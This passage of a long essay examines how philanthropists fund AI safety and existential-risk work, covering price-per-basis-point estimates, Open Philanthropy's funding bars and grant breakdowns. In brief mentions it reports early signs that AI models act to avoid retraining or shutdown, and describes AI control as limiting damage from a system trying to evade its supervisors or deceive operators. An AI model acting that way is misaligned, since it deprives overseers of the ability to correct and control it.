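Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have paid for some AI safety work even if nobody there had been a longtermist, though less of it and with less emphasis on the most extreme outcomes. This assumes Karnofsky would still have heard the warnings. The people who warned him in 2007 also told him about Bostrom's argument, and he later credited the effective altruism movement with much of the attention AI risk had received. Longtermism may have mattered most by leading a few people to study the problem earlier than anyone else would have.

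### An old name returns

In 2014 Open Philanthropy called this work "global catastrophic risks". By 2018 Karnofsky was writing about long-termist buckets, and in 2021 the staff routinely divided themselves into longtermists and everyone else. The others were first called "short-termists", then "near-termists", before they settled on "global health and wellbeing". Berger disliked the earlier names partly because they implied that the dispute was about population ethics or discounting the future.

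Berger's Open Philanthropy update in early 2025 returned to the term "global catastrophic risks" and did not mention longtermism. The work had changed less than the terminology. In 2021 the longtermist side covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. In 2025 there were programmes on AI, biosecurity and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which supports people who want to work on such risks. The biosecurity grants still covered extreme dangers such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

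Berger gave no reason for the name change, so it is weak evidence of a change in ethics. His stated reasons for funding AI safety were the 2016 forecast, the speed of recent progress, and early signs that models sometimes act to avoid retraining or shutdown. He asked whether Good Ventures should spend much faster because transformative AI now seemed closer. Someone with no interest in distant generations could agree with all of this, especially since more of the possible victims are already alive if the danger comes sooner.

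Later budgets will also be weaker evidence of anyone's moral views, because a growing share of the money comes from donors other than Good Ventures, who are committed to different causes. Berger warned that the distribution of grants across causes had become a less accurate guide to what the leadership would recommend if it could choose freely.

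## The price of a basis point of existential risk

Open Philanthropy's buckets roughly determined how much money would go to longtermist work, but not which longtermist grants to make. Global health donors can compare charities by their cost per life saved. Some longtermists proposed a similar measure for their own grants, the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point.

If a $50 million programme would cut the probability of existential catastrophe this century from 10% to 9.99%, its price is $50 million per basis point. Few grants are that large, so *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make a basis point, so a $1 million grant that averts one microdoom costs $100 million per basis point.

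A donor can use a price like this to compare an AI safety laboratory with a vaccine stockpile, to turn down anything that costs more than a maximum, called the funding bar, and even to rule out whole fields. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million over a century, or a hundredth of a basis point. A donor who will pay at most $100 million per basis point should spend no more than $1 million on asteroids, even to remove the danger completely. The same bar would justify spending up to $1 billion on climate change, which Ord puts at one in a thousand, and up to $100 billion on AI, which he puts at one in ten.

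### Worth, last grant and best grant

People who put a dollar figure on a basis point of existential risk may mean the value of averting it, the cost of averting it through the last grant in a budget, or the cost through the best grant available. Suppose a donor values a basis point at $4 billion and has $260 million to spend. Four projects would each lower the risk by one basis point, at costs of $10 million, $50 million, $200 million and $2 billion. The donor can fund the three cheapest, so the best grant costs $10 million per basis point and the last one costs $200 million. The fourth project costs less than the donor thinks it is worth, but the donor can't afford it.

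The donor should compare each new proposal with the last grant its budget covers, which reduces risk by one basis point for $200 million. If another project would achieve the same reduction for $150 million, the donor should fund it instead. The donor should reject a project that would do so for $1 billion, even though that is only a quarter of what the donor thinks the reduction is worth.

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, illustrates the confusion with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, but it would be silly for him to pay $6,000 when excellent headphones cost less than $500. He suspects that the same mistake has inflated valuations of longtermist projects.

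In 2021 he valued a basis point of risk reduction at upwards of $70 billion. He assumed a steady population of 7 billion, valued each person's year at $5,000 and discounted later years at 5%, which made the whole future worth $700 trillion. In his later essay, he wrote that funders should be eager to buy a basis point at $5.4 million. The first figure is about 13,000 times the second, but they don't conflict, because the first is an estimate of the value of survival and the second is a guide to spending a limited budget.

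Government cost-benefit analysis also starts from the value of survival. It produces very large sums because US agencies value an American life at $10 million or more, as Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* These sums don't help a donor choose between two AI safety grants. To choose between AI safety and bed nets, a donor needs to know what the next grant in each field would achieve.

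### The guesses of 2021

In November 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the EA Forum how much effective altruists should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. Zhang's range was $100 million to $1 billion. Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million if the estimate of the risk reduction was solid, and would go up to about $300 million for urgent grants. Zhang leaned weakly against paying $1 billion and opposed anything far above $10 billion.

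Zhang estimated the range without measuring it. People had recently become willing to fund a project without learning much new about it, and Zhang inferred the price they now seemed ready to pay from that change of mind. NunoSempere describes the result as a gut feeling about the pool of grants.

SoGive, a British charity evaluator, later collected the answers, including Zhang's, and put their median at about $1 billion. The respondents had used very different methods.

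Simon Skade guessed that if effective altruists had $50 billion and lost all of it, existential risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 17%. If they lost only $2 billion, he guessed it would rise to 10.13%. By these guesses, the last $2 billion reduces risk by 13 basis points, at about $154 million each. The average cost over the whole $50 billion is lower, about $71 million per basis point, because donors fund the best projects first.

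Zach Stein-Perlman initially felt comfortable saying that $50 million of well-directed money could reduce existential risk by a basis point. He then asked whether he would take that much away from longtermist organisations in exchange for a basis point. He decided he wouldn't, so he halved his estimate.

A respondent called Khorton estimated that a basis point is worth $3.5 billion by multiplying 700,000 lives, which is one basis point of 7 billion, by the $5,000 it costs a good charity to save a life. The estimate doesn't depend on what any existential risk project costs.

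William Kiely worked backwards from an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who had said he expected grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. Kiely reasoned that if $4,250 given to a health charity saves one life, the same sum given to the fund must save between 10 and 100. Saving the 800,000 lives in a basis point would then cost between $34 million and $340 million. Kiely called this method wrong. It assumes that the fund does more good than a health charity, so it can't be used to test whether that is true.

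### Cotra's last dollar

The best-known high figure came from Open Philanthropy. Its "last dollar" project, Cotra told 80,000 Hours, started from the idea that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A foundation that means to give everything away should therefore estimate how much good its last dollar will do, spend now on whatever beats that estimate, and keep the rest for later.

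In global health, Open Philanthropy could use GiveDirectly as a lower limit. GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor people, and it could absorb more money than the foundation had without its results getting much worse. Cotra looked for "the GiveDirectly of longtermism". AI safety was a poor candidate because it had so few people to fund. Biological research is expensive and employs many more people, so she chose work to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines against whole families of viruses, rapid detection on site, and stockpiles.

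The money would bring forward the date at which civilisation could develop a vaccine or antiviral within weeks. If that ability arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, it would remove part of one year's existential risk from pathogens. In a hypothetical example, if that risk is two basis points a year and a fast response halves it, gaining the ability a year early removes one basis point of risk. Cotra estimated that the whole programme would cost about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point.

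She meant this as a conservative estimate of how much good the last dollar could do, so it is an upper limit on the price. She expected Open Philanthropy to spread its money over several fields, and thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time. The aim was to find out whether longtermists could, if they had to, spend all of the foundation's capital on something reasonable. Zhang at first read the $20 billion as Open Philanthropy's funding bar, and couldn't reconcile it with the much cheaper grants the foundation seemed to be making.

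The estimate did not change how fast Open Philanthropy expected to spend, because the organization was already short of suitable grantees. Cotra had begun another estimate, focused on AI, for ten interventions that would each take a tenth of the money.

### A fund that never opened

Zhang (2022), in *.01% Fund*, proposed an organisation that would give $30,000 to $10 million in seed money to projects that could, if everything went well, lower existential risk by more than one basis point (0.01 percentage points), at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Bigger funders would take over the projects that did well early on. Zhang complained that longtermist proposals rarely explained clearly how success would reduce existential risk and never quantified the reduction, and hoped that a definite target would make applicants more ambitious.

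The condition "if everything went well" makes the target easier to hit than it sounds. A $100 million project that would remove one basis point if it succeeded, but has a one-in-ten chance of success, costs $1 billion per expected basis point.

The fund would mostly have left AI to others, because Zhang thought people understood AI risk too poorly for the calculation to be very useful. That is a serious limitation because, by Ord's estimates, AI accounts for more than half of all existential risk this century. When a commenter asked by how many basis points existing longtermist projects had reduced existential risk, Zhang had no model for any of them and suggested making rough estimates for large future engineering projects instead.

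By September 2022 Zhang had no plans to launch the fund. Zhang also warned that the $100 million to $1 billion range was "relatively off-the-cuff", that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower, and that too many people might base large decisions on the range.

### Thresholds for AI safety

SoGive wanted a threshold for deciding which longtermist charities to recommend. It already treated £5,000 as a good price for saving a life, which gives £4 billion per basis point if only the present population counts. When it counted future beings as well, the figure rose as high as £2.5 × 10⁵⁵. Every charity would pass that test, because all the money in the world comes to at most about £10¹⁴. SoGive tentatively settled on £750 million, the median of the forum answers converted into pounds.

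SoGive's figures also depend heavily on whether "risk" means the risk this century or the risk over humanity's whole future. Suppose humanity could last another 800,000 years and 10¹⁴ people could live in that time. Lowering the chance of extinction over the whole period by one basis point would be worth £50 trillion at £5,000 a life. But if the risk would otherwise be one in six every century, it would have to fall to about 0.11% per century to achieve this, a reduction of 1,656 basis points. SoGive therefore valued each basis point of reduction in the risk per century at about £30 billion.

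SoGive also commissioned NunoSempere's essay, which he wrote some years before he published it in July 2026. To find a price per basis point that funders should be eager to pay, he divided his estimate of all the money available for reducing existential risk ($3–15 billion) by his estimate of the total risk over roughly a century (7–30%). For example, dividing $9 billion by 18%, or 1,800 basis points, gives $5 million per basis point. His full calculation gives $5.4 million. If donors could remove every basis point at that price, they could eliminate existential risk with the money they had. So $5.4 million would be a very good price, but the calculation doesn't show that anyone can reduce risk at that price.

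For an upper limit, he imagined a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces a risk from 100% to zero. This would cost roughly $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He argues that donors should reject any project that costs more than that per basis point, because expanding it could not solve the problem even with all of humanity helping.

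His estimate for AI safety research is based on the field's whole history. He assumed that it had included between 300 and 10,000 people, that each had cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, and that together they had lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. This gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive's editors suspected that the field was smaller and had done more good than he had assumed, which would lower the price, but also that each person had cost more, which would raise it.

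Because the range is so wide, the donor's choice of average matters. The mean price in this model is about $94 billion per basis point, because researchers achieve almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes the price in those cases extremely high. The mean number of basis points per million dollars is 0.136, or about $7 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed sum who wants the largest expected cut in risk should use the $7 million figure. Using the $94 billion figure would make the same research look over 12,000 times worse.

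A commenter on SoGive's thresholds guessed an even lower figure, saying that campaigns to slow AI down could reduce existential risk by a basis point for $1 million. Published estimates for particular AI safety charities remained scarce. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) was still asking whether any existed. He illustrated the kind of estimate he wanted with a hypothetical example in which giving $10 million to an organisation would lower extinction risk from AI by 0.01–0.1% by 2035, or $1–10 million per basis point.

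### Dollars per living person

With eight billion people alive, reducing existential risk by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation. Dividing the price of a basis point by 800,000 gives the cost per life saved, which a donor can compare with the cost of saving a life through global health. If a global health charity saves a life for $5,000, existential risk work saves present lives at the same expected cost when a basis point costs $4 billion.

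| Estimate | Price per basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on SoGive, slowing AI | $1 million | $1.25 |
| NunoSempere, price at which to buy eagerly | $5.4 million | $7 |
| Stein-Perlman, well-directed money | $25 million | $31 |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research (median) | $27 million | $33 |
| Kiely, worked backwards | $34–340 million | $43–425 |
| Zhang | $100 million–1 billion | $125–1,250 |
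| Skade | $154 million | $193 |
| SoGive, tentative threshold | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| NunoSempere, upper limit | $3 billion | $3,750 |
| Break-even with a $5,000 charity | $4 billion | $5,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety (at most) | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Cotra, pathogen research | $20 billion | $25,000 |

Only two estimates are above the break-even line, and both are deliberately on the pessimistic side. If the others are right, paying to reduce existential risk by a basis point would save present lives for less money than a very good health charity does. But several of these figures are limits on what a donor should pay, not estimates of the actual cost, and Kiely's already incorporates the comparison with health charities.

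The conversion also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. If half the risk a grant removes is of permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies, the cost per life saved doubles. Zhang defined existential risk even more broadly for the forum question, as the risk of permanently losing more than half of the future's potential value.

A convinced longtermist has less reason to care about the exact break-even price. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, even Cotra's $20 billion per basis point is two cents a life. Such a donor would use the price mainly to choose between existential risk projects. Only people who give future generations little or no weight would need it to choose between AI safety and bed nets.

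### Why nobody can check the price

A health charity can compare deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but NunoSempere points out that a randomised trial of existential risk work would need more than one world. Some of the dangers may also appear only in the future, which Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe as an unusual obstacle to learning which strategies work. Even a reliable poll of experts would not help much. Ord's 10% estimate for AI and the 5% median among machine learning researchers are 500 basis points apart, so a change of one basis point would be undetectable.

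NunoSempere thinks funders probably can't use natural experiments such as comparing fellowship applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. He recommends estimating more immediate results instead, such as research papers or mentoring. A funder could use those estimates to tell which of two fellowships produces more research, but comparing a fellowship with a vaccine stockpile would still require someone to guess how much risk the research removes.

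Choosing the grant that looks most cost-effective makes estimation errors worse. Suppose 100 projects each cost $1 billion per basis point, and honest estimates are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. A donor who picks the project with the lowest estimate will expect to pay close to $100 million per basis point but actually pay $1 billion. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Applicants who write their own estimates add to the problem. A commenter on Zhang's proposal gave the example of ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, whose in-house estimates were too optimistic and put some funders off.

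Zhang admitted that a fund that asked for numbers might end up with projects that together claimed to save ten Earths. Zhang replied that people who argue in words make the same errors without noticing, and that larger funders could be more sceptical before paying for expansion. The first point seems right. The second is less convincing, because larger funders would have better evidence on whether a project was well run but still couldn't observe whether it had reduced the risk.

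Many of the estimates also have a common origin. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa derived a private list of prices from Zhang's range. SoGive's threshold is the median of the answers to Zhang's question, and Stein-Perlman contrasted his answer with Zhang's. Zhang was somewhat reassured that other people had reached similar numbers independently, but warned about "information cascades", in which people copy an estimate and later readers mistake the copies for confirmation.

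Copying figures can also introduce mistakes. NunoSempere lists the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, in which $8–20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and gives the price as $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price on those settings would be $133–333 million per basis point. One of the published figures must be wrong, and a donor who used his price could be off by a factor of more than 80.

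A grant may also raise the risk. Berger had already worried that warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. NunoSempere adds Anthropic and says the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, was involved in the creation of all three. In his estimate for AI safety research, he counts only the good it may have done. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by two basis points and a 40% chance of raising it by two. Counting only the good outcome gives an expected reduction of 1.2 basis points, at $83 million per basis point. Subtracting the harm leaves 0.4, at $250 million per basis point. If the chances were even, the expected reduction would be zero. NunoSempere suggests that donors could fund only work that seems unlikely to backfire, such as interpretability (research into what goes on inside AI models), though he concedes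 that even this might draw attention to how powerful AI could become.

Finally, a project's price per basis point depends on risks it does not address. Another commenter on Zhang's proposal imagined a project that eliminates a 1% risk. If there are no other risks, the project reduces total risk by 100 basis points. If humanity also faces an independent 99% risk, total risk falls only from 99.01% to 99%, which is one basis point. The project therefore looks 100 times more expensive per basis point in the second case, even though it multiplies the chance of survival by the same amount in both. On this measure, someone who expects AI to kill everyone should pay much less for biosecurity than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about the risks from pathogens.

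### Setting a bar without a price

Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar for longtermist grants in late 2022 because the FTX Future Fund had collapsed, Meta's shares had fallen, and more people were applying for money. It paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a new standard. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how it set that standard.

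Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous eighteen months, and added some from funders connected with FTX. They were supposed to rank one grant above another if the foundation would choose it when it could make only one of the two. They used rough estimates of impact where they had them and a good deal of intuition, and sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the result into tiers.

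He then worked out how much the foundation could afford. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year uses it up in roughly twenty years, and 5.5% in about fifty. He assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money. The staff agreed to fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. About 40% of the foundation's recent longtermist spending would have reached the fourth tier or better, and about 70% would have reached the fifth or better.

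Karnofsky thought the ideal method would be to estimate the value per dollar of every grant and fund those that beat the worst grant the foundation would ever otherwise make, which is Cotra's last-dollar rule. He had tried this and watched others try it, but no attempt had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to override his informal judgement. He didn't think the approach was hopeless, but he expected doing it properly to take far more time than anyone had given it, and he preferred that his staff spend that time finding and assessing grants.

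The tiers referred to particular grants, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish the list, so outsiders could not see where the bar was. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said this made its staff more hesitant to set up longtermist organisations than global health ones. In global health the bar is public. GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, and expected this to add around $90 million in grants that year.

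Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) suggests that the foundation still relies mainly on judgement. In it, Abbey Chaver describes mapping the security research that AI seems to need, estimating how many people work on each part, and looking for people to fill the gaps. Trevor Levin asks which piece of evidence would be most likely to change his mind about a proposal, then gets it, sometimes by calling an expert for fifteen minutes. Chris Bakerlee tests an applicant's assumptions and considers how the project could do harm. None of them mentions a price per basis point, though the article is a recruitment piece and may leave out calculations made elsewhere in the organisation.

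Open Philanthropy's 2023 ranking still favoured preventing extinction over preventing lesser disasters, even though it set no price on a basis point of existential risk. Karnofsky suspected that most of his colleagues had ranked grants by impact per dollar on the long-run future, using the reduction in existential risk as a rough proxy. A programme that could save millions of people in an ordinary pandemic, but would hardly affect humanity's chance of survival, would probably have ranked low even if nobody had tried to calculate its effect in basis points.

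## Which AI harms the money reached

A donor who followed Maxipok strictly would spend almost nothing on present harms, and would fund work against survivable disasters only if it also lowered existential risk. The grants closely match the first prediction. The second is hard to test because most work against an AI takeover or an extinction-level pandemic also protects against less severe versions of the same disaster.

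### What the four donors give

Coefficient Giving gives far more than the other funders. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the work) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

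Tallinn's fund expected to distribute $34.9 million after its 2025 round, up from $19.9 million a year earlier, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
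| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | over $60 million | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million | $35 million | $20–40 million expected |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | about $3 million | closing |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, some covering several years, and its AI total may leave out some policy grants. Longview's total includes work on nuclear weapons and the welfare of digital minds. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have not published a payout report for a long time, so its figure is a rough estimate. Even so, Coefficient Giving clearly supplied most of the money, and its choices largely determine which harms the field addresses.

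Its public grants database shows only some of those choices. Berger wrote in early 2025 that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says those other donors supplied over $200 million across all causes in 2025, more than double the 2024 total.

### One donor's grants, sorted by harm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to study because it published the amounts of its 2025 grants. The list has 88 entries totaling $34.3 million. Most of the grants are for general support, so their stated purpose is little evidence of which harm Tallinn hoped to prevent. The table below therefore counts each grant once, in full, under the recipient's main line of work.

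| Recipients' main work | Examples | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, testing and controlling advanced AI | MIRI, Palisade Research, AI Futures Project | $10.7 million | 31% |
| AI policy, law and journalism | AI Policy Institute, RAND, Tarbell Center | $13.2 million | 39% |
| Pathogens | SecureDNA, SecureBio, Panoplia Laboratories | $2.3 million | 7% |
| Harms AI does now, at least in large part | Center for Humane Technology, CivAI, a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell | $1.2 million | 4% |
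| Other or unclear | Lightcone Infrastructure, Metaculus, Ovelle Bio | $6.8 million | 20% |

The smallest named share, the 4% for present harms, is a high estimate because two of its three recipients also work on larger dangers. Adding the AI & Democracy Foundation and the Tarbell Center, which supports all kinds of reporting on AI, would raise it to only about 6%.

The policy grants can't be divided between classes of harm. A law that makes developers test their models before release could catch both a system that deceives its operators and one that helps a terrorist grow a virus. The pathogen grants also apply to more than one class of harm. SecureDNA offers software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop somebody from making a pathogen that would kill a million people or one that would kill everyone.

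Concentration of power has no row of its own because work against it is scattered among the policy and research groups. The best available measure is how applicants labeled their proposals. They could mark a proposal as serving "freedom" (from concentrated authority), "fairness" (to people with little power) or both. Applications marked for freedom, alone or with fairness, received $11.8 million, or 34% of the total. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since $10.7 million of it went to applicants who ticked both boxes, and applicants had an incentive to tick any box that might bring in more money.

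The panels' choices make the categories even harder to separate. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund asked three recommenders to judge proposals for freedom and three to judge them for fairness. It expected each panel to recommend $2–4 million, but the freedom panel recommended $14 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million. The freedom panel supplied nearly all of MIRI's $1.6 million, although MIRI's main concern is AI that nobody can control. It also supplied most of the $706,000 for the research group led by Kulveit, who fears that people will lose influence gradually. The fund acknowledges that recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the distinction lost much of its meaning.

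Kasirzadeh, who argues that ordinary AI harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe, sat on the fairness panel. If she is right, some of the money for fairness work also reduces existential risk. But the amounts are small, and the fairness panel was the only one to recommend less money than the fund had expected.

About 28% of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute too. The sorted amounts therefore show what he and his advisers wanted to support, and some recipients may receive less.

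### What the largest donor bought

Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown of its funding by type of harm, but it has described its largest recent grants. It gave $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years for work that includes AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to evade its supervisors. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress and economic effects, received $68 million over three years.

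About $240 million of that $308 million funds research whose most obvious purpose is preventing a loss of control. Epoch's data are useful to anyone worried about AI, including people who study unemployment. None of the four grants is mainly for a present harm. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples to illustrate its growing ambition, so they don't show how it divided the rest of the money.

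An older set of grants bears on both misuse and loss of control, which overlap. Berger reports that in 2024 the technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Governments and AI companies already use some of these benchmarks to measure whether models can help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. The same tests help people judge how much damage an agent could do without human assistance.

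The biosecurity budget is one rough sign of how much money goes to disasters that could kill millions. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. That ratio is consistent with Ord's estimates, which attribute most existential risk to AI. It also fits a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon, which the foundation gives as a main reason for moving quickly. Not all of the biosecurity money concerns AI, because people could cause a pandemic without AI.

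AI companies themselves pay for some of the work on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps run an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes grants for tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and for a benchmark for attacks on industrial control systems. One recipient was SecureBio, which Tallinn also supports.

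### "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI"

Funders set out what a grant must be for in their calls for proposals, before they compare applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, required projects to "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". That wording comes from an AI-generated summary of the call. The call covered law, policy, international coordination and technical research, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. In 2024 the foundation also invited proposals for programmes and events related to "global catastrophic risks", and Longview judges grants from its public fund by their effect on such risks.

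A project to check whether recruitment software rejects disabled applicants would fail this test, however many people the software had wronged, unless the group proposing it could explain how the discrimination might lead to a catastrophe. A project to reimburse victims of voice cloning would fail for the same reason. A project to stop criminals from using AI to design a virus that would kill ten million people would pass, even though humanity would recover from the outbreak.

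The calls therefore exclude most present harms but not non-existential catastrophes. As written, they impose a much milder ranking than Maxipok, because applicants don't have to mention extinction. The people who choose among eligible proposals may be stricter, as Karnofsky's suspicion about his colleagues' 2023 ranking suggests. The wording of the calls and the list of winners don't show how many good proposals against survivable disasters lost to proposals against extinction.

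Coefficient Giving spends heavily on people alive now but very little on the harm AI is doing to them. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, to pay for programmes that save and improve lives in poor countries. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. A near-termist could defend this split by arguing that a dollar spent on malaria may well do more good than a dollar spent on auditing recruitment software.

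### Who pays for present harms

The largest philanthropic effort aimed at AI's effects on society is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced in October 2025. They planned to spend $500 million over five years on projects concerning democracy, education, work, culture and personal security. That averages $100 million a year, whereas Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

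The two groups of donors overlap somewhat. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but it has also given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* record for 2025 and 2026 lists the grants.

Companies also spend on present harms, in very uneven amounts. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on children's safety, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Two months earlier it had committed $1 billion to helping the operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Cyberdefence is hard to place on the ranking because it addresses both present harms, such as ransomware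 that closes one hospital for a week, and potential catastrophes, such as an attack that cuts off power across a continent.

Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, twice Humanity AI's average annual budget across all its work. Some other company programmes sound similar but have a different aim. In June, for example, Anthropic pledged $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers in charities to help the charities use AI. The fellowships may benefit the charities, but they also spread the technology and do little for people who have lost their jobs to AI.

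Most public spending on these harms isn't labeled as AI spending. Police forces investigate voice-cloning fraud from their ordinary budgets, courts hear discrimination claims, and governments pay unemployment benefits whatever caused the job loss. Banks also reimburse some defrauded customers. Nobody has a reliable total for how much of this spending AI causes, but it could easily exceed all philanthropic funding for AI safety. By contrast, police forces and courts had no budget for preventing an AI takeover when Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015.

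The low share from longtermist donors is therefore poor evidence that society neglects present harms. It is more plausible that independent groups studying those harms are short of money. A court can compensate one rejected applicant, but somebody first has to discover that the hiring software systematically rejects disabled people, and neither its maker nor the employer has much reason to look. Philanthropy is a natural source of funds for that work, but philanthropists now give several times as much to work on catastrophic risks. That difference does not show whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

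### The money of 2026

Fortunes from two AI companies could change these proportions. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the company, its staff and its founders will give to charity from their new wealth.

The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued that stake at about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund has no timetable for payouts, but paying out 5% of its present value each year would come to $3.7 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

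Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) singles out only one problem for the fund, the effect of AI on workers, and says "bolder approaches may be needed" there. The fund might give large sums to established charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic will keep its research on AI safety and interpretability inside the company, because that work also has commercial value. If the fund follows the example of workers, its money will go mainly to a harm that longtermist donors have ranked low.

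Employees' plans are less clear. About half take part in a donation scheme in which the company matches pledged shares, at three to one for longer-serving staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at a share price of $95. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Those who use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no spending deadline, could wait much longer.

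Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's stock-market filing called these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients. In January, Fortune (2026) presented the pledge as a response to the inequality AI could bring. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare hope to benefit. Some observers expect groups connected with effective altruism to gain most, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to that movement. Since effective altruists also fund malaria nets and campaigns for hen welfare, those ties don't show how much would go to preventing extinction.

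Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that potential recipients remember the collapse of FTX, which gives them reason to be careful with these sums. But the expected money is already affecting grants. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding organisations now partly so that they can use later donations well, so its own ranking of harms will influence which groups are large enough to receive them. Pollard quotes Berger as saying that he does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

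The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion in October. Its three initial priorities include curing diseases and "AI resilience". The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. These areas range from present harms to existential risk, and the foundation has not publicly ranked them.

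Several of the OpenAI Foundation's announced grants promote the benefits of AI rather than address its dangers. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets that could help researchers treat disease. The foundation is also giving $50 million to 163 community organisations in the United States to explore how AI might help the people they serve (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). With the Rockefeller Foundation, it has announced another $50 million to help cities improve public services with AI. A longtermist would probably rank all three well below alignment research. Someone worried about discrimination or surveillance might not rank them much higher, since a city that adopts AI to run its services can also use it to watch its residents.

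## Whether a small cut in risk is worth so much

Someone can accept the total view and still doubt that lowering existential risk by one basis point is worth a trillion lives. Longtermists get that figure by multiplying 10¹⁶ future lives by 0.0001, which assumes that surviving this century secures all later ones. If later centuries are dangerous too, most of those lives may never exist. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calculated how much difference this makes.

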